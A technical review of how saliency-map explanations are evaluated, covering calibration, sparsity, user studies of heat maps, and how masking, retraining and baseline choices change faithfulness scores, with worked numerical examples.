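Earlier metrics had tested the calibration of saliency maps, in a broad sense, before Gomez and colleagues introduced DC and IC in 2022, although Gomez and colleagues believed that none had. Ancona and colleagues correlated sums of saliency values with changes in the output in 2017, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did the same for single features in 2018. Both measures depend on the sizes of the saliency values. Bhatt and colleagues stated the goal as proportionality in 2020.

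Unlike DC, infidelity with single-region masks also separates the shifted map from the proportional one, because after rescaling it is zero only if the predictions are proportional to the actual changes.

A narrower version of the claim is better supported. The earlier papers usually called what they measured faithfulness or fidelity, while Gomez and colleagues gave the match between magnitudes and effects its own name, calibration. They also took the effects from the deletion and insertion curves, which the earlier measures did not. DC and IC therefore take little computation, whereas sensitivity-n takes another 100 runs for each image and group size.

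### Measures that prefer opposite maps

The measures can rank the same two maps in opposite orders, and better sampling won't remove the conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes each measure by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. Infidelity averages squared errors, while the measures from Ancona et al. and Bhatt et al. use a correlation, so they can disagree even on identical masked images. Before rescaling, the peaked map scores better than the proportional one on infidelity but worse on every correlation in the table.

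Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can also conflict with comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the k most important features. Comprehensiveness is essentially one point on a deletion curve. For example, a map with values of 0.37, 0.38, 0.15 and 0.10 for the four regions has an infidelity of 0.008, far better than the 0.086 of the unscaled proportional map. But it ranks B highest, so its comprehensiveness at k = 1 is 0.25, worse than the proportional map's 0.50.

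They argue that the choice must be justified by the setting in which people use the explanation. They discuss the notices in which American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. These notices list reasons without numbers, so an applicant can't be misled by wrong proportions between them, and listing the right reasons matters more than low infidelity. Wrong proportions can mislead the reader of a heat map with a colour scale, because the scale shows the magnitudes.

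### Testing the ratio of the top two features

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested proportions directly in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, with a check on just two features. They borrowed metamorphic testing from software engineering, where testers who don't know a program's correct output check whether its outputs are consistent with one another. They studied the Rashomon effect, in which several models predict about equally well but have different explanations.

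They used two public datasets. California Housing has 20,640 entries with 8 features for predicting house values, and Wine Quality has 1,599 red wines with 11 chemical measurements for predicting a quality score. They standardised the features, so each value is the distance from the average in standard deviations. For each dataset they trained 85 candidate models from six families, including linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks, and kept those whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for housing, all boosting models, and 27 for wine, comprising 16 tree ensembles such as random forests and 11 boosting models.

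They then computed SHAP and LIME values for 50 test inputs and added a fixed amount to one feature at a time. In the proportionality test, they shifted each of the two features with the highest saliency values and divided one change in the prediction by the other. The explanation passed if this ratio was within a tolerance, γ, of the ratio of their saliency values. A simpler test checked whether shifting the top feature changed the prediction more than shifting the bottom one.

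| Result | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, top against bottom feature | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Failures, ratio of the top two | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |
| Rank correlation of values and changes | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| "Irrelevant" features that still had an influence | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |

The last row gives the share of features with saliency values near zero whose shift still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than a tolerance. Random saliency values gave a rank correlation of about zero and a share of 100% in the last row, so the real explanations contained information about the models.

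Two further tests compared models with each other. If two models had the same top feature, shifting it usually moved both predictions in the same direction. This failed in 1 to 2% of cases on housing and 14% on wine. If two models had different top features, each should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. This failed for 66 to 76% of such pairs, but they were uncommon. They made up 10 to 12% of all pairs with SHAP. With LIME, they made up 3% on housing and almost none on wine, where nearly every model had the same top feature.

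Spieker and colleagues conclude that the magnitudes are poorly calibrated even when the order is right. They also warn that a failed test is a reason to investigate further and doesn't necessarily mean the explanation method is at fault. The tolerance and the small shift are both reasons for that caution.

#### The tolerance

The failure rate depends on the tolerance γ, but Spieker and colleagues don't give a value for it. In the four-region example, the true ratio of A to B is 2. The ratio is 2 in the proportional map, 1.33 in the shifted map, 1.11 in the flattened map and 10 in the peaked map. With a tolerance of 0.5, only the proportional map passes. At 0.7 the shifted map passes too, and at 1 only the peaked map fails.

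If the tolerance applies to the plain difference between two ratios, the test result also depends on which feature is the numerator. Ratios of 12 and 15 differ by 3, but their inverses, 0.083 and 0.067, differ by less than 0.02. Comparing the logarithms of the ratios would avoid this, because inverting a ratio only changes the sign of its logarithm.

Comparing the 33 to 70% with the 6 to 26% therefore doesn't show how much worse the magnitudes are than the order. Random values would fail the top-against-bottom test about half the time and the ratio test at a rate that depends on γ. The first test also uses the easiest pair of features to put in order, while the ratio test uses the top two, which may be nearly equal. A closer comparison would check the order and the ratio of the same pair.

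#### SHAP values and small shifts

SHAP values should not generally be expected to predict how the output responds to a small change in the input, because they measure each feature's contribution compared with a baseline. Ancona and colleagues call this kind of attribution global. They call an attribution local if it describes the response to a tiny change, as gradients do.

The paper's example is a model that predicts future capital as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. Someone who puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second will have $115,000. The first investment contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000, so a global attribution gives the first 10.5 times the value of the second. But an extra dollar adds $1.05 if put into the first investment and $10 if put into the second. Both descriptions are correct, yet the global attribution fails the ratio test badly.

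Standardising the features reduces the mismatch between SHAP values and responses to a fixed shift, but doesn't remove it. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, while the response to a fixed shift depends only on the weight. Suppose a house is 1.5 standard deviations above average on one feature and 0.5 on another with the same weight. The first feature's SHAP value is three times the second's, but shifting either feature by the same amount changes the prediction equally. The same mismatch can cause failures in the test that compares top and bottom features.

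Small shifts are even harder to interpret for the models that Spieker and colleagues kept, because tree ensembles, including the usual boosting models, predict in steps. A small shift may cross no threshold and leave the prediction unchanged, or cross one and make the prediction jump. The ratio of two such changes can be zero, very large or undefined, however good the explanation is. The size of the shift therefore matters a lot, but Spieker and colleagues chose it from preliminary experiments without fully studying its influence.

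LIME fits a linear model to predictions near the input, so its weights can be closer to local slopes than SHAP values are. If the mismatch between SHAP values and local slopes explained most of the failures, LIME should fail less often. It does on the housing data, where it fails in 33% of cases against 51% for SHAP, but on the wine data the two rates are almost equal. Something else must be causing failures on the wine data, perhaps correlations between the measurements.

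Correlated features cause a problem for SHAP in particular. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways of treating an absent feature. The first replaces it with reference values regardless of the other features, and the second averages over values that are plausible given the features still present. Both give the same Shapley values when the features are independent, but they generally differ when the features are dependent. With the second method, a wine's density could receive a high Shapley value because it is correlated with the alcohol content, even if the model never uses density. Shifting the density alone would then not change the model's output.

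The ratio test is still relevant to people who want to act on an explanation. A homeowner who reads that one feature has twice the SHAP value of another may conclude that improving the first will raise the predicted price twice as much. The failure rates are a good reason not to draw that conclusion. To test SHAP values as contributions, the experiment should replace each of the top two features with its reference value and compare the changes in the prediction. An exact SHAP explanation of a linear model passes this test at any tolerance. For a model with interactions, even an exact explanation can fail, because a Shapley value averages a feature's effect over many combinations of features and this test measures the effect in only one.

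## Sparsity, and how readers see saliency values

Unlike the measures described so far, the sparsity metric of Gomez and colleagues doesn't use the model's responses. It is the maximum of the rescaled map divided by its mean, and the rescaled maximum is always 1, so

sparsity = 1 / mean(s′), where s′ = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min).

A high value means that most of the map is close to its minimum. For the four example maps:

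| Map | Rescaled values, A to D | Mean | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1, 0.375, 0.125, 0 | 0.375 | 2.67 |
| Flattened | 1, 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| Peaked | 1, 0.091, 0.040, 0 | 0.283 | 3.54 |
| Shifted | 1, 0.375, 0.125, 0 | 0.375 | 2.67 |

With four regions, sparsity ranges from 1.33, when three regions share the top value, to 4, when only one region is above the minimum. The upper limit equals the number of regions, so a 7-by-7 map can reach 49 and a 14-by-14 map can reach 196. A fine map can therefore score higher than a coarse one just because its brightest spot can be smaller.

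Rescaling also stretches small differences. Values of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 are nearly equal, but their sparsity is 2.00, the same as for values of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

A single low value can also change the sparsity. Suppose the image has a fifth region. If the proportional map gives it a value of 0, the sparsity is 2.50. If the region lowers the class score and gets a value of −1, rescaling pushes the other regions up towards 1, so the sparsity falls to 1.67 even though the original positive values are the same.

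### Sharp maps of the wrong region

Reversing the peaked map, so that D gets 1.0 and A gets 0.01, leaves its sparsity at 3.54, but the reversed map's deletion AUC is 0.66, the worst possible for this image, and its DC is −0.62. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity ignores the class score and intend it to complement the other metrics.

They were also cautious about its value to readers, writing that "one could argue" that a precise focus makes a map easier to understand and leaving the question to a future experiment. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, uses the same ratio but says without that caution that high sparsity makes a map clearer and easier to understand, and can significantly influence users' trust. If high sparsity does increase trust, that is partly a problem, because the reversed map would gain as much trust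 as the peaked one.

### Gini index, entropy and compactness

The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, can also measure concentration. It averages the differences between all pairs of values and divides by twice the mean:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |s_i − s_j| / (2n²·s̄).

It is 0 when all n regions have the same value and approaches 1 when one region out of many has everything. Entropy instead treats each region's share of the total saliency, p_i, as a probability:

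H = −Σ p_i·log p_i.

Low entropy means high concentration. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, trace the use of entropy on heat maps, and of a rougher indicator, the size of the compressed image file, to Samek and colleagues. Both measure much the same property as sparsity and are older than the work of Gomez and colleagues, who describe sparsity as previously unstudied.

| Map | Sparsity | Gini index | Entropy (base 2) |
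|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2.67 | 0.33 | 1.74 |
| Flattened | 2.00 | 0.07 | 1.99 |
| Peaked | 3.54 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Shifted | 2.67 | 0.11 | 1.97 |

The Gini index and entropy both give the shifted map and the proportional map different scores, because neither subtracts the minimum first. In these forms, they only suit maps without negative values.

Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, proposed a score that also takes account of the model. They study misclassified photographs, and their maps mark small parts, such as a bird's foot, that would tip the network towards the correct class. Their Compact Activation Score is

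ξ = C × P_T / P_A,

where P_T is the number of cells in the full feature map, P_A is the number of non-zero cells in the fine-grained map, and C compares the total activation in the fine-grained map with that in the full one. If the fine-grained map covers 5 of 49 cells and C is 0.8, the score is 0.8 × 49/5 = 7.84.

For a map that contains only zeros and ones, P_T/P_A equals the sparsity. For a graded map the two can differ a lot, because the count treats a value of 0.01 the same as a value of 1. P_T/P_A is 1 for all four example maps, even the peaked one.

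Even with C included, the score can't replace a faithfulness test. On bird photographs with VGG16, Zhang and colleagues' method scored 8.96, against 6.45 for FG-CAM, an existing method. But FG-CAM had the better insertion AUC, 39.3% against 34.3%.

### Sharpening a calibrated map

The constant factor between values and effects in a calibrated map cancels in the formula for sparsity, which leaves only the effects v:

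sparsity = (v_max − v_min) / (v̄ − v_min).

In the four-region example, this gives a sparsity of (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.25 − 0.10) = 2.67, which is the same for every calibrated map of this image. A calibrated map is concentrated if the network relies on one small region and broad if it relies on the whole animal. Sharpening either map would change its proportions, so it would no longer be calibrated.

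For example, squaring the values of the proportional map gives 1.0, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Sparsity rises to 3.15, but A now looks 25 times as important as D, when the true ratio is 5. DC falls only from 1.00 to 0.99, while MAS insertion falls from 0.66 to 0.55.

Sharpening can improve a map that is too flat. Raising the flattened map's values to the fifth power gives 1.0, 0.59, 0.33 and 0.17, which is close to the proportional map. When Gomez and colleagues sharpened a Score-CAM map, DC rose and IC fell, so whether sharpening improves or worsens calibration on a real network can depend on the masking procedure.

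Higher sparsity is therefore not always better if the map should also be calibrated, because the effects determine the right value. A map can have that value without being calibrated, since the shifted map also has a sparsity of 2.67.

### What the colour scale does to the values

Software often rescales a saliency map to run from 0 to 1 before assigning the colours that readers see. In a map of positive values, such as the proportional map, this sets the weakest region to zero and exaggerates the ratios between the other values, especially those near the minimum. For example, the ratio of A to C grows from 3.3 to 8. Dividing by the maximum without subtracting the minimum would keep every ratio.

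Rescaling a map with negative values also moves its zero point. If the values run from −0.2 to 0.5, a region with no effect ends up at 0.29 and looks mildly important. A colour scale with a neutral colour fixed at zero avoids this. *See What I Mean?* (2025), which proposes a model of how people understand explanations, displays heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in three colour scales. Two of them, blue-white-red and "coolwarm", have a neutral middle, while the third, "cividis", runs from dark blue to yellow without one.

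Rescaling each image separately also makes colours incomparable between images, because the top region always gets the brightest colour. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) shows maps both with a scale fitted to each map and with one scale for all. The maps come from random masking, which gives irrelevant cells some credit when they are visible together with relevant ones. On the common scale, the gap between relevant and irrelevant cells shrinks as the masks reveal them together more often. A scale fitted to each map hides this because it stretches even a small gap to the full range of colours.

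### Predicting the model with the help of a map

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether saliency maps help people predict a network's output. They recruited 64 people with a technical background and used a VGG16 network that recognised 20 kinds of object. For each of 14 new images, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's decisions and predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of the examples, but nobody saw a map of the new image.

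Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, and those without maps 55.1% (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one image out of 14. The effect size, η², was 0.063, so having maps accounted for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. Both groups scored below the 71% they would have got by answering "yes" every time, since the network reported the object in 10 of the 14 images, including 4 where it was wrong.

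The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed features that the network might use. Those that a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, made up 83.9% of the features listed with maps and 54.6% without (η² = 0.295). Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that noticing a feature isn't enough, because users still can't tell how far the score would fall without it. A calibrated map would give the relative sizes of those drops, at least for the image it describes.

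The experiments in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations by example, not saliency maps, though Gomez and colleagues cite them as evidence that saliency maps do little for understanding or trust. Participants judged a classifier's right and wrong answers at different error rates, with or without similar examples as explanations. The examples affected only how people perceived the errors. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), which reports two experiments of this kind with 349 people, examples made wrong answers seem more correct. Error rates above 4% reduced trust. The result is a useful warning about explanations in general, but it has little bearing on saliency maps.

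*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, provides better evidence on heat maps. Saliency maps improved performance in some of the studies, but null results were more common, and the maps sometimes made performance worse. They also led people to agree with the model when it was wrong. The small benefit that Alqaraawi and colleagues found fits this pattern, but results varied so widely with the task and the images that it isn't a reliable estimate for other settings.

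A bad map can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 people studied a few examples and then predicted a classifier's output on new ones. One group saw maps calculated from the image alone, without the classifier, and these maps made them worse at predicting its decisions. This shows that the content of a map matters to users, but the uninformative maps could differ from the real ones in order, proportions and concentration at once, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

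### How readers judge the values

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, examined how people read saliency magnitudes. They gave every word in 150 sentences a random saliency value and showed it as the strength of the word's background colour. Fifty crowdworkers then rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The 7,500 ratings depended on the colour, but also on things that should have been irrelevant, such as the word's length (short words got lower ratings) and its saliency rank within the sentence.

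Bar charts removed the effect of word length. Readers can therefore misjudge the proportions between saliency values even when the values are perfectly proportional, and changing the display is part of the remedy. This result doesn't settle whether the size of an image region distorts judgement in the same way, because a patch of fur has no equivalent of word length that readers know to ignore.

For images, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) compared ways of displaying the same saliency maps in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*. They divided 90 people into three equal groups. One group saw Grad-CAM maps as heat maps, one as contour lines and one as binary masks, which show or hide each pixel. In each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of one map and selected those that faithfully captured an object in the photograph.

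The heat maps differed in their two clipping points. Values below the lower point got the darkest colour, and values above the upper point got the brightest. Clipping can create ties but never reverses the order of two regions, so it changes how concentrated the saliency values are while nearly preserving their order. For example, clipping the rescaled proportional map at 0.25 and 0.75 turns 1, 0.375, 0.125 and 0 into 1, 0.25, 0 and 0, and raises the sparsity from 2.67 to 3.20.

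The lower clipping point influenced people's choices most. Narrowing the range around the same midpoint, which increases the contrast, made little difference. As the overlap between map and object improved, approval rose faster for heat maps and contours than for binary masks, which suggests that people use the gradations. In the contour and mask groups, people also preferred low-entropy maps, whose saliency is concentrated in high-contrast areas.

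This gives some support to the idea that readers like concentrated maps. But the study compared the entropy of different maps, and participants judged only how well a map matched an object, so a map that correctly showed a network relying on the background would have done badly.

### The experiment that is still missing

None of the studies above measured how well people understood a model when maps of its decision varied in calibration or sparsity but kept the same order of saliency values. The question that Gomez and colleagues left to user studies therefore appears to remain open.

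Recent studies mostly vary something other than sparsity. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people identified objects from heat maps and masked images. The study matched the size of the highlighted area across methods so that none could score better by revealing more of the picture. Only the location of that area varied, whereas a test of sparsity needs to vary its size and hold its location fixed. Participants also chose the clearest map, but they had been told to avoid overly broad ones, so their choices can't show whether people prefer concentrated maps without prompting.

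*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) had 200 people identify which object in a photograph a heat map highlighted, with and without a correction to the attribution method. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate gradient maps from three differently trained networks for sufficiency and trust. In both studies, the ranking of regions by saliency can change along with the saliency values, and in the second the network also changes.

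An interactive display can also separate order from magnitude. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) showed 24 people a mock-up that used a binary mask instead of heat-map colours, with a slider to grow or shrink the mask. Moving the slider reveals which regions rank highest but not how much more they matter. Comparing this display with a calibrated heat map of the same decision would show whether seeing the proportions helps readers.

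A more direct test would be to show each group of readers one version of the same map (proportional, flattened or peaked) and ask how far the class score would fall if a given region were masked. A reader who knew the effect of masking A and trusted the peaked map would expect masking B to lower the score a tenth as much, when it actually lowers it half as much.

Such a study would need many participants. Alqaraawi and colleagues found a difference of about half a standard deviation between participants who saw saliency maps and those who didn't. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% probability takes roughly 64 people per group. Gomez and colleagues expect the difference between two kinds of map to be smaller. If it were half as large, each group would need about 250 people.

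## How masking choices change the effect being measured

Apart from sparsity, every measure so far compares a saliency map with how the class score changes when part of the input is altered, usually by masking. In the four-region example, masking A always lowered the score by 0.50. In a real photograph, the effect of masking a region also depends on which other regions are visible, how the network reacts to damaged images, what replaces the masked region, and whether the class score is a logit or a probability. The same map can therefore look well or badly calibrated depending on how regions are masked and how the score is measured.

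### Regions that interact

Suppose a photograph has three regions. A and B each contain a sheep, C contains only grass, and a map gives them saliency values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. One network gives a class score of 1 if at least one sheep is visible, and another gives a score of 1 only if both are. Masking and revealing the regions in saliency order, as for DC and IC, gives these results:

| Network | Drops on masking A, B, C | DC | Rises on revealing A, B, C | IC |
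|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sheep is enough | 0, 1, 0 | 0.19 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.76 |
| Both sheep are needed | 1, 0, 0 | 0.76 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.19 |

For the first DC, the saliency values differ from their average by 0.267, 0.067 and −0.333, and the drops differ from their average by −0.333, 0.667 and −0.333. The products of the paired differences add up to 0.067. The squared differences add up to 0.187 for the saliency values and 0.667 for the drops, so the DC is 0.067/√(0.187 × 0.667) = 0.19.

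Both rows use the same map and baseline. When either sheep alone is enough, the entire drop comes when the second sheep is removed, and the entire rise comes when the first is added. A large gap between DC and IC can therefore come from the network, even if nothing is wrong with the map.

A better map also can't close the gap. If either sheep alone is enough, the drop always comes when the lower-ranked sheep is masked, so no map can reach a DC above 0.50. A map can reach an IC of 1.00 only by giving one sheep all the saliency, and its DC is then −0.50.

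The definition of calibration, s_A/s_B = v_A/v_B, assumes that each region has one effect. Here, masking A doesn't change the score while B is visible, but removes the whole score once B is masked. If v means the effect of masking a region in the intact photograph, v_A/v_B is 0/0.

Shapley values avoid the problem by averaging over all orders. If either sheep is enough, each gets 0.5, because it adds 1 in the half of the orders where it comes before the other. If both are needed, each also gets 0.5, because it adds 1 in the half where it comes after the other. C gets 0 in both cases.

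This gives every region a number, and the numbers add up to the class score. But two networks that work differently get the same map. No single masking step ever changes the score by 0.5, so the map has a DC and an IC of 0.50 for both networks, and a reader who expects masking one sheep to remove half the score will always be wrong.

In a deletion test, the saliency map describes the intact image, but most steps use an image that has already lost many regions. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, tried recomputing the map after every deletion. With the usual fixed map, integrated gradients scored better with absolute values than with signed ones. With updated maps, the signed values did better, and signed gradient methods scored highest. They suggest that the sign matters more when little of the image has changed. Updating the map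 tests a method more fairly, but it evaluates a series of maps, and the reader of a heat map sees only the first.

### Images unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the model was trained on, such as a photograph with black squares. If the class score falls after masking, the cause may be the missing content or the masked image's unfamiliar appearance.

Gomez and colleagues compared altered and intact images using UMAP, which plots a network's internal representations in two dimensions and tries to keep similar images close together. They plotted 100 masked or blurred bird images, produced while computing DAUC and IAUC, alongside 500 intact test images. They used a ResNet50, with Grad-CAM++ determining the order in which regions were masked or unblurred. As the masked area grew, the representations moved towards a single point, as expected, since every image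 ends up black. But images with only 40% masked were already well away from the intact ones. Blurred images also moved away, though apparently less far.

The UMAP plot supports the concern but doesn't show how much it matters. Long distances in such plots are hard to interpret, and a bird classifier should represent an image without a bird differently from one with a bird, even if the masking is perfect. Gomez and colleagues raise a similar point and suggest changing the metrics so that an object always remains in the image. They also acknowledge that DC and IC have the same weakness as Deletion AUC and Insertion AUC.

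In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification had survived, so most of the drop must have occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the original network.

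### Retraining: ROAR

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed retraining as part of the test, under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy means a better map.

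They did this for 18 methods on three datasets, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each setting. Basic gradient maps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Only methods that combine the squares or the variance of many noisy gradient maps clearly beat the random ranking.

Retraining exposed a bad feature ranking on a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of the 16 features were informative. The ranking was the worst possible, with the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, removing those features soon reduced accuracy, so the ranking looked reasonable. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 useless features (75% of the total) were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

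ROAR's drawback is that it tests retrained networks, while the maps explain the original one. If the original network relied on one of two sheep in an image and a map correctly marks that sheep, a retrained network can learn to use the other, giving the correct map a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the problem of redundant features. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a way to generate baselines, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset than a measure of one particular model.

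*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) constructs a case where RemOve-And-Retrain (ROAR) gives the best possible score to a map that contains no information about the model. An image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. Half of the maps mark the first pixel and half mark the second, depending on the model and the explanation method. When the marked pixel is removed, a retrained network can still predict the label if the map marked the second pixel. If every map instead marks the first pixel, regardless of the model, the retrained network can only guess, which gives the best possible ROAR score.

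They found a similar effect on real images. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Yet on three datasets, with nine kinds of map and three removal rates, Gaussian blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Some of the improvements were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive.

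The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. On the bird dataset, retrained accuracy was 71% when half the image was removed as scattered random pixels, but 28% when the same area was removed as one random rectangle. Scattered pixels are easy to fill in from the pixels around them. The random ranking that Hooker and colleagues used also removes scattered pixels, so a method with blocky maps could beat it even if those maps contained no information about the network.

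ROAR also uses only the order of the saliency values, so it can't test calibration. Adapting it for DC would take a lot of compute, because DC requires a score after every masking step. For a 14-by-14 map, that means retraining 196 networks for each saliency method.

### Better infilling: ROAD

ROAD, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids retraining by making the removed pixels less conspicuous. It fills them in using the surrounding pixels instead of a fixed colour. This also addresses a problem that Hesse and colleagues describe, in which the shape of the mask reveals the class. For example, if a map outlines a bird precisely, greying out the marked pixels leaves a grey silhouette of a bird.

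But blurry maps still score better under ROAD. In tests by Song and colleagues, Gaussian blurring improved 78 of the 81 ROAD scores, slightly more than with ROAR.

Filling the masked regions with realistic content from a generative model creates a different problem. *Back to the Baseline* gives the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A faithful map marks the snow, so deletion removes it first, but a good generative model replaces it with more snow. The class score hardly changes, which makes the faithful map look unfaithful. Realistic infilling works best when the missing content can't be guessed from the rest of the picture, but backgrounds are usually easy to guess.

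Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid leaving holes in the image by using an adversarial attack to change every pixel slightly, in a way that harms the network's prediction. They then restore the original pixels in saliency order. If the map is good, the class score should recover quickly. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did best among 16 methods on 15 combinations of dataset and network.

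That result is surprising, because Hooker and colleagues found ordinary SmoothGrad worse than a single gradient map. The results probably differ because the tests measure different effects. The attack moves each pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that lowers the class score. Moving pixel i lowers the score by roughly ε·|g_i|, where g_i is the gradient at that pixel, so the size of the gradient is close to the ideal map for this test. Nieradzik and colleagues keep the images close to real photographs, but they measure how sensitive the network is to a pixel, which can differ a lot from how much the pixel contributes.

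### Fine-tuning with one patch missing

Hesse and colleagues keep the masking but train the network to handle it. They divide each image into 16 patches and train an existing network for 30 more epochs, blanking out one random patch in half of the images. Because the choice of patch is independent of the class and the saliency map, the patch's position carries no information about either, and one fine-tuned network can be used for every saliency method.

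The test then blanks out each patch alone and records the drop in the class logit. It adds up the saliency values inside each patch and calculates the Spearman correlation between the 16 totals and the 16 drops.

Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so this is another test of order. All four example maps would score a perfect 1.00. Replacing the rank correlation with cosine similarity would turn it into a test of calibration, and this would take little work because the totals and drops are already available.

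Fine-tuning did what it was meant to do. On images with the most damaging patch removed, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 41.94 to 53.97%, while accuracy on intact images went from 76.12 to 76.92%. It also changed the ranking of the methods:

| Method, on ResNet-50 | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from random images | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
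| Integrated gradients from a black image | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |

Grad-CAM clearly led before fine-tuning but fell behind one version of integrated gradients afterwards. The methods still ranked similarly in the two tests, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Their scores are low, whereas BagNet-33 reached 0.797. BagNet-33 scores small patches separately and averages their logits, so image regions interact far less than in an ordinary network.

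The fine-tuned network differs slightly from the original. Its probabilities for the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between two separately trained networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Hesse and colleagues argue from this and other checks that fine-tuning leaves the features nearly unchanged.

A more serious limitation is that the test removes only one patch at a time. In the photograph where either sheep is enough, removing any single patch has no effect, so the patches can't be ranked. Hesse and colleagues accept this simplification, arguing that every explanation has to simplify the network somehow. The patches are also coarse. With 64 of them, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to compare.

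### The baseline changes the effects

Even a linear model, which has no interactions and can't be confused by strange images, gives different effects with different baselines. If pixel i has value x_i and weight w_i, replacing it with a baseline value b_i lowers the score by w_i·(x_i − b_i). Suppose one pixel has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and another has a value of 0.2 and a weight of 3:

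| Change to the pixel | Drop for the bright pixel | Drop for the dark pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with black (0) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Replace it with grey (0.5) | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| Replace it with white (1) | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| Lower it by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

When pixels are masked with black, the bright pixel has 1.5 times as much effect on the class score as the dark one. When they are masked with grey, the dark pixel has a negative effect on the class score. When both pixels change by the same amount, the dark pixel has three times as much effect as the bright one. A saliency map can be calibrated for any one of these rows but not for all of them.

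*Back to the Baseline* proves that the best methods for such a model change with the baseline. With a zero baseline, the best deletion order follows w_i·x_i, which is the order that integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE produce. With added noise, the paper concludes that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best, since the order then depends on the weights alone. (The noise in the printed proof is always positive, so it raises the score wherever a weight is positive, and the order that minimises deletion AUC would be the reverse of the one stated. Subtracting the noise fixes this.)

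The paper also tested more than 15 saliency methods on real networks, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and baselines that included noise, single colours and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline for both a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, so choosing a suitable baseline could often make a particular method rank first.

Insertion rankings were much steadier on ResNet50, but the paper attributes this to a flaw in the metric. Insertion starts with an image that is all baseline, so it rewards any method that quickly makes the image look normal again, whatever the baseline is. The paper measured how unusual an image was to the network by the distance from its internal representation to that of its nearest neighbour in ordinary data. By this measure, about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out of distribution, compared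 with about 20% of the deletion score. Subtracting deletion AUC from insertion AUC didn't produce stable rankings either.

None of the usual baselines both removed the information and kept the images familiar. The paper's remedy is to generate a baseline for each network by searching for an image that produces zero activations just before the final layer. This baseline balanced the two goals better than the others did. Part of the advantage follows from the design, because zero activations can't be further from the training data than they are from the training image with the weakest activations. Each network also gets a different baseline, which complicates comparisons between networks.

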